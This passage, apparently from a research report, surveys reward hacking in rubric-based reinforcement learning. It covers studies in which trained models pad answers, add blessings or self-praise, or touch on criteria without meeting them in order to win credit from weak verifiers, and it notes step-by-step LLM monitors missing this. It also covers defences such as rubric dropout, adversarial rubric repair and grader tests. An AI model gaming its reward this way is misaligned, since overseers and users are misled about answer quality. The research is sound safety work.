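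Evidence that safety cases improve decisions comes mostly from professional experience. Haddon-Cave criticizes safety cases but calls them invaluable when used properly. He also describes testimony from an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Senior executives told that inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were, but it also heard that safety cases were bureaucratic and relied too much on outside experts. Nobody can tell from accounts like these how many accidents safety cases have prevented, or from one disaster how often they fail.

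There appears to be no published controlled experiment that compares how many errors reviewers find, or how long they take, when given the same argument as ordinary prose versus a list of claims. Hobbs tested whether the choice of notation affects how authors structure a safety argument, not how reviewers assess it.

The closest human evidence may come from Bologna and colleagues, who compared physicians' ratings of whole medical answers with their ratings of individual sentences. But the study measured agreement rather than errors found, and the physicians had no list of evidence or assumptions. A direct test could plant errors in both a memo's factual claims and its unstated assumptions, then compare how many of each kind reviewers find in the two formats in the same amount of time.

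## How criteria become targets that outputs learn to satisfy

Authors who know the criteria can aim at them, and so can a model whose training rewards it for meeting them. Either can raise a score by improving the work or by making it look as if it meets the criteria. Which approach is more effective depends on how much effort each takes and how often the verifier accepts work that only appears to meet the criteria.

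### When appearance costs less than substance

A simplified model, invented for illustration, makes the comparison exact. Suppose that really meeting a criterion costs an author s units of effort and always earns the credit. Making the output look as if it meets the criterion costs d units and earns the credit with probability q. A unit of effort earns an average of 1/s credits through substance and q/d credits through appearance, so appearance pays better whenever

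q/d > 1/s

One criterion for the research memo might be that it compares its result with earlier studies. Reading those studies takes ten hours (s = 10), while writing a paragraph that only mentions a few titles takes one (d = 1). If such a paragraph passes 30% of the time (q = 0.3), the author averages 0.3 credits an hour by writing it and 0.1 by reading the studies. The check deters the author only if q falls below 0.1, which means the verifier has to catch more than 90% of these paragraphs.

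Authors can also do honest work on some criteria and write only a paragraph for each of the others. Suppose the rubric has ten such criteria and the author has 30 hours. Honest work on three criteria earns 3 credits. Honest work on two and a paragraph for each of the other eight takes 28 hours and earns an average of 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4 credits. The score is higher even though the memo meets two criteria instead of three.

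The model leaves out honesty, reputation and any penalty for getting caught, all of which favor substance. But its main point does not depend on the numbers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) proved a more general result about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus. One of the paper's examples was paying teachers by their students' test scores.

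In the 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and penalizing schools based on their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared those results with Kentucky students' scores on a national assessment that had no consequences for schools. Between 1992 and 1996, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. The two tests covered somewhat different material, so the scores did not have to rise equally, but a gap this large suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the state test.

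### How training finds the cheaper route

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. A verifier scores each answer with a rubric, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

During training, answers that really meet a criterion can earn less total reward than answers that only appear to, if the policy produces them much less often. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, of which one meets a difficult criterion and eight only appear to. If the verifier passes the real one and has a 30% chance of passing each of the eight, the real one earns 1 credit and the eight together earn an average of 2.4. About 70% of the reward for this criterion then goes to answers that don't meet it. Retrying against a fixed test selects wrong work that happens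 to pass. Training also changes the policy so that its next answers are more likely to pass in the same way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this goes. (This is a different Mahmoud from the one who studied clinical examinations.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own automatically generated rubric.

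For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training. On answers produced before training, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one matched it on 92% in both subjects.

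### Credits that the panel rejected

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

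The starting levels do not prove reward hacking, because random verifier errors can also raise them. A verifier that errs at random will wrongly credit different criteria at each check, so its errors keep appearing among the new credits, while a real improvement usually counts as new only once. For the same reason, the share of errors among new credits will tend to rise when the policy simply stops improving.

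In the medical run with the weak verifier, the verifier's scores kept climbing, while the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then leveled off and stood at 0.36 at step 450. Random errors would not produce this widening gap, so it is the better evidence that the policy was learning what the weak verifier would wrongly accept. Larger policies had the same problem. Versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their share of rejected new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

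Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with a different grader, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, so by this measure it still ended better than it started. (Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

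### Three kinds of undeserved credit

To find out why the verifiers gave undeserved credit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. This table illustrates all three, using invented answers and one of the study's own criteria. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

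| Verifier's mistake | Share of cases | Example of an answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass," with no mention of dilution |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Healthy women often have lower blood counts in pregnancy," from which the verifier infers the cause |
| Accepts a related claim or the right general topic | 29.4% | "Total blood volume increases during pregnancy" |

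The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes come from rubric checking itself rather than one model's blind spots. That is plausible, although both verifiers came from OpenAI and may share blind spots.

None of these answers is false, which is part of the problem. A policy can learn to write sentences that touch on many likely criteria without making the precise claim any of them requires.

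### A warning sign that needs no judge

Developers can't always afford to have three powerful models check every answer. The same study offers a cheaper warning sign, which uses only the policy itself. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write answers. They then calculated how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

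The average is over the answers' tokens (words or parts of words). The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write answers that satisfy the rubrics without seeing them. In both runs with the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, and it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's own scores didn't reveal the problem, since they kept rising almost to the end.

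In a check on this method, the panel scored the untrained medical policy at 0.25 when the policy saw only the question and at 0.75 when it also saw the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38, even after training. Task-specific criteria often state part of the answer, so a high score is weak evidence that an author who has seen the rubric knows the subject.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

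A better verifier doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The same three panel members judged the answers both with and without the task-specific rubrics.

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On the 432 questions where neither method produced a tie, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%. The judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

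| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** |

(Rounding explains the small mismatch for relevance.)

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. In a sample of 500 rubrics, presence criteria, which reward including something, held 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which reward avoiding faults, held 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead. As the earlier example of a padded answer showed, a rubric without an absence criterion can rank the worse answer first.

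Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are about the easiest criteria to meet, since the same disclaimer fits almost any medical question. The share met for criteria that required a specific fact rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

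The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The policy apparently made more mistakes because it said more, and a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more of them.

The judges' instructions tied the correctness rating to the number of errors. Suppose 5% of claims are false. An answer with 20 claims would have one error and a rating of about 5, while an answer with 60 claims would have three errors and a rating of about 3. Part of the fall in correctness ratings may therefore be another effect of length.

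The judges without a rubric were also not entirely neutral. They had no task-specific criteria, but they had to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating, and they were told to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical answers, but it favors the original model's shorter style, so judges with different instructions might have preferred the original model by a smaller margin.

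The reversal was smaller elsewhere. On HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's answers became only about two-thirds longer, their overall rating without rubrics fell from 4.64 to 4.41. In science, the policy trained with the strong verifier still beat the original model in 37.6% of comparisons without rubrics. Results were worse with the weak verifier in both subjects. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one.

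All the judges in these experiments were models. The panel members agreed reasonably well with human experts on a separate set of rubric verdicts, but no experts rated the trained policy's answers. The policies were small, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much results vary between runs. They also did not train a policy on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria, which would directly test their explanation.

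HealthBench scores under the strong verifier kept improving until late in training, even as judges without rubrics came to prefer the original model. HealthBench gives about 76% of its weight to presence criteria, so it may be rewarding the same expansion. But physicians wrote those criteria, and some patients presumably need the extra information. The trained answers could be better for a reader who wants full coverage and worse for one who wants a short, reliable reply.

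### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality, and a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to say when hacking began or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, combines two scores:

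training reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature could be certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, they could see whether the policy was improving its work or earning the bonus. They said hacking had begun when the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score was large and the feature was common in high-scoring answers.

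They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of four features and two kinds of task. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the special format in medical answers. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these features by chance and so rarely received the bonus for them.

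| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio before hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Special format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

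The odds ratio shows whether good answers were more likely than poor ones to contain the feature during the first 60 steps. If 30% of good answers and 20% of poor ones contain it, the odds are 0.3/0.7 and 0.2/0.8, and the ratio is 1.7. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. For both kinds of task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher.

Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Training makes good answers more common, along with the features that tend to accompany them, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. With only six cases, other explanations are possible, including how common each feature was initially. If the pattern holds more widely, though, policies will tend to start by exploiting the surface features that used to be the best evidence of quality.

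How quickly a feature spread depended on how hard it was to produce. Five of the six features spread rapidly within 100 steps, but the special format spread much more slowly. When asked to produce that format, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the simple model above, the format had a higher d.

Hacking also harmed the policies' real abilities, but not always enough to cancel the benefits of training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bonus scored 47.4. The policies that had learned to use certain words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly above the original. The one that had learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, all three hacking policies scored below the original model.

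Reading answers one at a time was a poor way to detect the hacking, because a single answer that wishes the patient well looks harmless. The problem becomes clear only when nearly every answer does it. Two LLM monitors that worked step by step each missed three of the six cases. An LLM agent that could compare early answers with late ones found all six, and the better of its two versions placed the start of hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference point.

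These experiments show how hacking develops once a judge has a fixed, known preference, but not how common or strong such preferences are in ordinary judges. The "ordinary" score also came from an LLM, Qwen3.5-27B, which presumably had its own biases.

### When rubric training beats the alternatives

Developers use rubric rewards because they often work better than the other rewards available for open-ended tasks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, an LLM used a reference answer to write a rubric of about seven or eight items. They mainly compared the resulting models with models trained using a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10.

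The best rubric method improved on direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in relative terms. The HealthBench result is open to doubt because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. The same model was the weak verifier in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, and the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, because padding can't make a wrong multiple-choice answer right.

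In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 of its other conversations. This helps separate the benefit of a rubric from that of a reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
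| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer helped about equally, and a rubric based on the reference answer helped a little more. This fits Lin's finding that much of the benefit in grading exams came from the official answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Policies trained with and without absence criteria both scored 37.2% on HealthBench in this study. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the LLM wrote poor absence criteria, because predicting a policy's worst mistakes takes expertise. But the result is weak evidence against giving absence criteria more weight. Most of HealthBench's weight is on presence criteria, so its scores could easily fail to reflect the harm that absence criteria are meant to prevent.

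These results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues because the two studies make different comparisons. One compares a rubric with a single rating as a reward, while the other compares a model before and after training with a rubric. Even if a rubric is the best reward available, a policy trained on it can still learn to pad its answers. The starting points also differed, as Gunjal's team began with a version of the model that had not yet learned to follow instructions and so had more room to improve.

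*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares judging with and without criteria more cleanly. For each of 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots, an LLM looked at answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist based on the ways an answer could fail. A large judge model then scored two answers to each instruction, item by item, and a short program also checked any item that code could settle exactly. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

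They trained other versions with a single overall score from the same judge, and with Skywork, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork reward model | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
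| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers satisfy specific requirements, so they suit a model trained on checklists. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4. Checklist training was the only method the researchers tried that improved all five. With the same judge and nearly the same prompt but no checklist, scores fell on all five.

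With Arena-Hard's adjustment for style, checklist training raised the score from 42.8 to 48.4. This gain is larger than the one without the adjustment, so longer or better-formatted answers don't explain all of the improvement. In early experiments, models sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material.

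The training method may also have limited hacking. The original model wrote all the answer pairs before training began, so the policy could not try new tricks on the judge and earn rewards for those that worked. The policies in the studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues could do this thousands of times.

The checklist judge was worse than Skywork at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On one set of difficult conversations, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with Skywork's 89.9%. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in training, when the answers change in response to its verdicts.

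### Right answers reached by unsound steps

Rubrics can also stop a model from gaming a simpler check. In mathematics, developers often reward a model only for the right final answer, which leaves the reasoning unchecked. Chen and colleagues therefore describe rubric rewards as a complement to rewards for checkable answers, as well as a substitute where no such answer exists.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model rewarded only for right answers. Some of its solutions contained what they call a miracle step, in which the working goes wrong or leads nowhere and the correct answer then appears without justification. In others, the model tested a rule on a few cases and declared it true for all numbers, or divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero.

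The model may have remembered some of the answers. When the researchers made it guess without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems on which its solution was unsound in some other way. Memory would explain how a failed derivation can end in the right number, but the evidence is only correlational.

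To reward sound reasoning, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem. The rubrics required, for example, that each step follow from the previous one, but allowed any valid method. A small model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 with these rubrics. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, one using these scores as the reward and the other using a reward for the right answer.

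They tested both on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, and gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. The model rewarded for right answers produced at least one sound and correct solution to 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with rubrics did so for 62.6%. Across the study's four benchmarks, the number of solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the number that ignored a necessary condition fell from 232 to 113.

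One kind of flaw became more common, as the number of solutions with an error that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed working, which leaves more room for small mistakes. If so, the increase resembles the extra false claims in the longer medical answers, but here the added detail came with a large improvement in what the researchers wanted.

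Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the small scoring model, and judged which final solutions were sound. A policy that had learned what Gemini scores highly could therefore look better than it was. Human judgments agreed well with Gemini's verdicts, and the checks showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model, which makes this less worrying.

This kind of rubric may be harder to satisfy by appearance than one that lists facts to mention, because each step has to support the next. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the small scoring model gave 10 out of 10 were unsound. The policy trained for only 200 steps, fewer than it took for self-praise to take hold in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, so a longer run might have taught it to write more such solutions.

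## Keeping criteria hard to satisfy without substance

The simple cost model suggests that reviewers can protect a rubric by lowering q, the chance that a superficial attempt earns the credit, or by raising d, the effort such an attempt takes. They can also keep authors from knowing which criteria they will check.

### Announced and random inspection

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyzed when inspectors should announce what they will inspect. If the police can patrol only a few miles of road and say which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers obey the limit everywhere when the expected fine exceeds the benefit of speeding, and nowhere when it doesn't. Secrecy works better when penalties are heavy or compliance is easy. Otherwise, announcing the locations at least gets drivers to slow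 down there. Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams, where announcing the questions can help students who find learning difficult.

Suppose the standard for a research memo has 20 items, each takes an hour to prepare, and the reviewer has time to check five. If the reviewer announces which five, the author prepares only those. If the reviewer instead picks five at random, and the author loses six hours for each missing item the reviewer finds, skipping an item carries an expected loss of 5/20 × 6, or 1.5 hours. That is more than the hour it saves, so the author prepares all 20. If the author loses only three hours per missing item found, the expected loss is 0.75 hours, so the author prepares nothing under random inspection and announcing the five items works better.

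Many authors will do part of the work because they have limited time. Suppose one has prepared 8 of the 20 items. If the review announces 5 of those 8, the author scores 100%, and the 12 missing items stay hidden. If the reviewer draws 5 of the 20 at random after the author submits, the expected score is 8/20, or 40%, and the chance of a full score is

8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 × 4/16 = 0.4%

A single draw is noisy, though. The same author has a 30% chance of scoring 60% or more and a 31% chance of scoring 20% or less. Random draws are more reliable for estimating the average quality of many works than for grading a single work.

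Sampling favors substance over appearance only by giving the reviewer more time for each item checked. A reviewer with 30 minutes can spend 6 minutes on each of 5 items instead of 1.5 minutes on each of 20, and so catch more superficial attempts, which lowers q. Without that extra time, checking each item with probability 1/4 would reduce the credits from an hour of real work and from an hour of superficial work equally, to a quarter of what they were.

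### Training on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, applied random selection to reinforcement learning. At each training step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and rewarded the policy on the rest. Within a step, they scored all answers to a question on the same criteria so that the scores remained comparable.

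They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to separate test questions with different rubrics. For the largest policy, trained on full medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

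The first two rows below are averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between the judges | 40.3 points | 38.4 points | 37.2 points | 29.5 points |
| Stronger judge's highest score at any time | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |

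Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score from the stronger judge still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, since even the run with the full rubric reached 67.5% at that point. But finding the peak requires regular checks by a judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

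The medical gain is less convincing than the science gain. It may be due to chance, because most conditions had only one run. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions twice with the same dropout rate, the stronger judge's averages were 23.1% and 26.2%. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.9-point gain in the table.

The reason dropout helps is also uncertain. On average, it shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same proportion, which makes no difference after the training algorithm rescales the scores, so any effect must come from the noise it adds. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first answer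 and 1 point for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward less steady for a trick that satisfies only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing, removing each independently with a 50% chance eliminates all three only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they are removed as a block. Block removal raised the stronger judge's average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the smaller medical policy, whose repeated runs gave inconsistent results.

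### Adding criteria while the policy trains

Random selection can't help with a fault that no criterion covers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with rubrics written by people and added criteria during training. For each question, the current policy generated eight answers, and so did a comparison model, which was either the original model or the policy from the previous step. An LLM compared the answers in pairs and turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into weighted criteria. After it merged duplicates, about eight new criteria remained.

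One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Comparing that answer with a more focused one exposes the padding, and a new criterion can then discourage it.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests and expert science problems, with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. They report gains of up to 8% over training with the human-written rubrics alone. The tests included both answers judged by LLMs and GPQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

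They also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. This supports adding the missing criteria, but an LLM can also add irrelevant ones. Comparing two versions of a policy may also show no difference if both have learned the same trick. Comparing with the original model should make such a trick easier to see, although comparing with the previous step's policy worked about as well in their experiments.

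In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revised existing criteria as well as their weights. They first tested whether verifiers detect missing content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived, but the verifier gave credit to an answer that only said guidelines differ by region.

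MetaRubric makes this harder in several ways:

- The verifier gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and has evidence for it. The lowest of the three counts.
- Each training question has a twin in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age, so a generic answer is less likely to do well on both.
- After each stage of training, an LLM proposes clearer wording for a criterion. The change takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement is still the same.
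- Groups of criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, but a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

For most tasks, a small model must also answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, which tests whether the facts are really there.

The clearest results come from PubMedQA, where the policy answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a research abstract. The answers are fixed, so no judge is needed.

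| Policy | Before training | Standard training | Best of three other training algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beats standard training by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but beats the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8. Each configuration had a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

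Reusing the revised rubric did not reproduce the benefit. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, was 8.8 before training and 13.0 after MetaRubric. GPT-5.5 graded the responses. When Fan and Yoon trained the model from the start with the finished rubric, it scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from standard training with the original rubric. Criteria revised to catch mistakes a policy makes late in training may be a poor guide for a policy that is still making basic mistakes.

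### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Another approach is to revise the rubric before training, using answers better than the policy can yet write. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a rubric's mistakes matter most among the best answers. In the kind of training they analyze, the ideal policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where u is the answer's score and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the original model. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 148 times as large for an answer that scores 1.0 as for one that scores 0.5. Wrongly giving a mediocre answer the top score therefore does far more harm than misranking two poor ones.

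Their method scores a set of strong answers with the current rubric and selects the top two. An LLM then adds or refines criteria to capture what distinguishes them, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until a new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different rubrics. The win rates below are from comparisons with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

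| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers from various models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 also decided the win rates, so these rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. The researchers chose this design so that the rubric's author and the final judge would have the same standard. The HealthBench gain is better independent evidence because physicians wrote those criteria, although the criteria mostly reward responses for what they include. In longer runs, policies trained with the best rubrics also declined eventually, but much later than the others.

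The improved rubrics were still poor at separating two strong answers. Their agreement with GPT-4.1's preference on such pairs rose from 40.3% to 47.9% after four rounds of revision with varied answers. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

More specific criteria can also raise d. In the earlier example, a memo had to compare its result with previous studies, and just mentioning some titles earned credit faster than making an honest comparison. Requiring the sample size and main result of each study would force the author to open the studies even to write a superficial paragraph. If that takes four hours and the pass rate stays at 30%, superficial work earns 0.075 credits an hour, less than the 0.1 for honest work.

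### Attacking a rubric before using it

A rubric's author can also look for weaknesses by trying to cheat. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this process. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied dropout.) Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
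3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The verifier confirms that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has not damaged the valid criteria.

The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted change. In a simple example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

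The researchers measured how often each rubric gave the higher score to the better of two existing answers, with half credit for ties. The figures are averages over nine sets of answer pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes flaws but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Model writes an answer without a deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
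| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The two partial versions show that it helps to write a flawed answer and confirm the flaw instead of just imagining what might go wrong. Four of the nine sets come from JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness, so the result doesn't rest only on a model's preferences. However, the same LLM served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, and may have missed the same flaws in all three roles.

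Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 33.6% when trained with RubricArmor, compared with 30.2% with rubrics written directly and 32.4% with the best competing method.

This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking. Training lasted about 47 updates (calculated from the batch size and number of passes through the data), whereas the decline in the medical dropout experiment began around step 240. The step sizes may differ, but a short run gives a policy little time to learn new ways to exploit the reward.

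A reviewer can run simple tests on a grader by hand. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) recommends testing a grader with an empty answer, an irrelevant one and a copy of the facts in the question, all of which should score near zero. Adding padding to an answer should not raise its score, and removing a decisive argument should lower it. Nagl notes that passing these tests shows only that known attacks fail.

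### Why errors are harder to list than requirements

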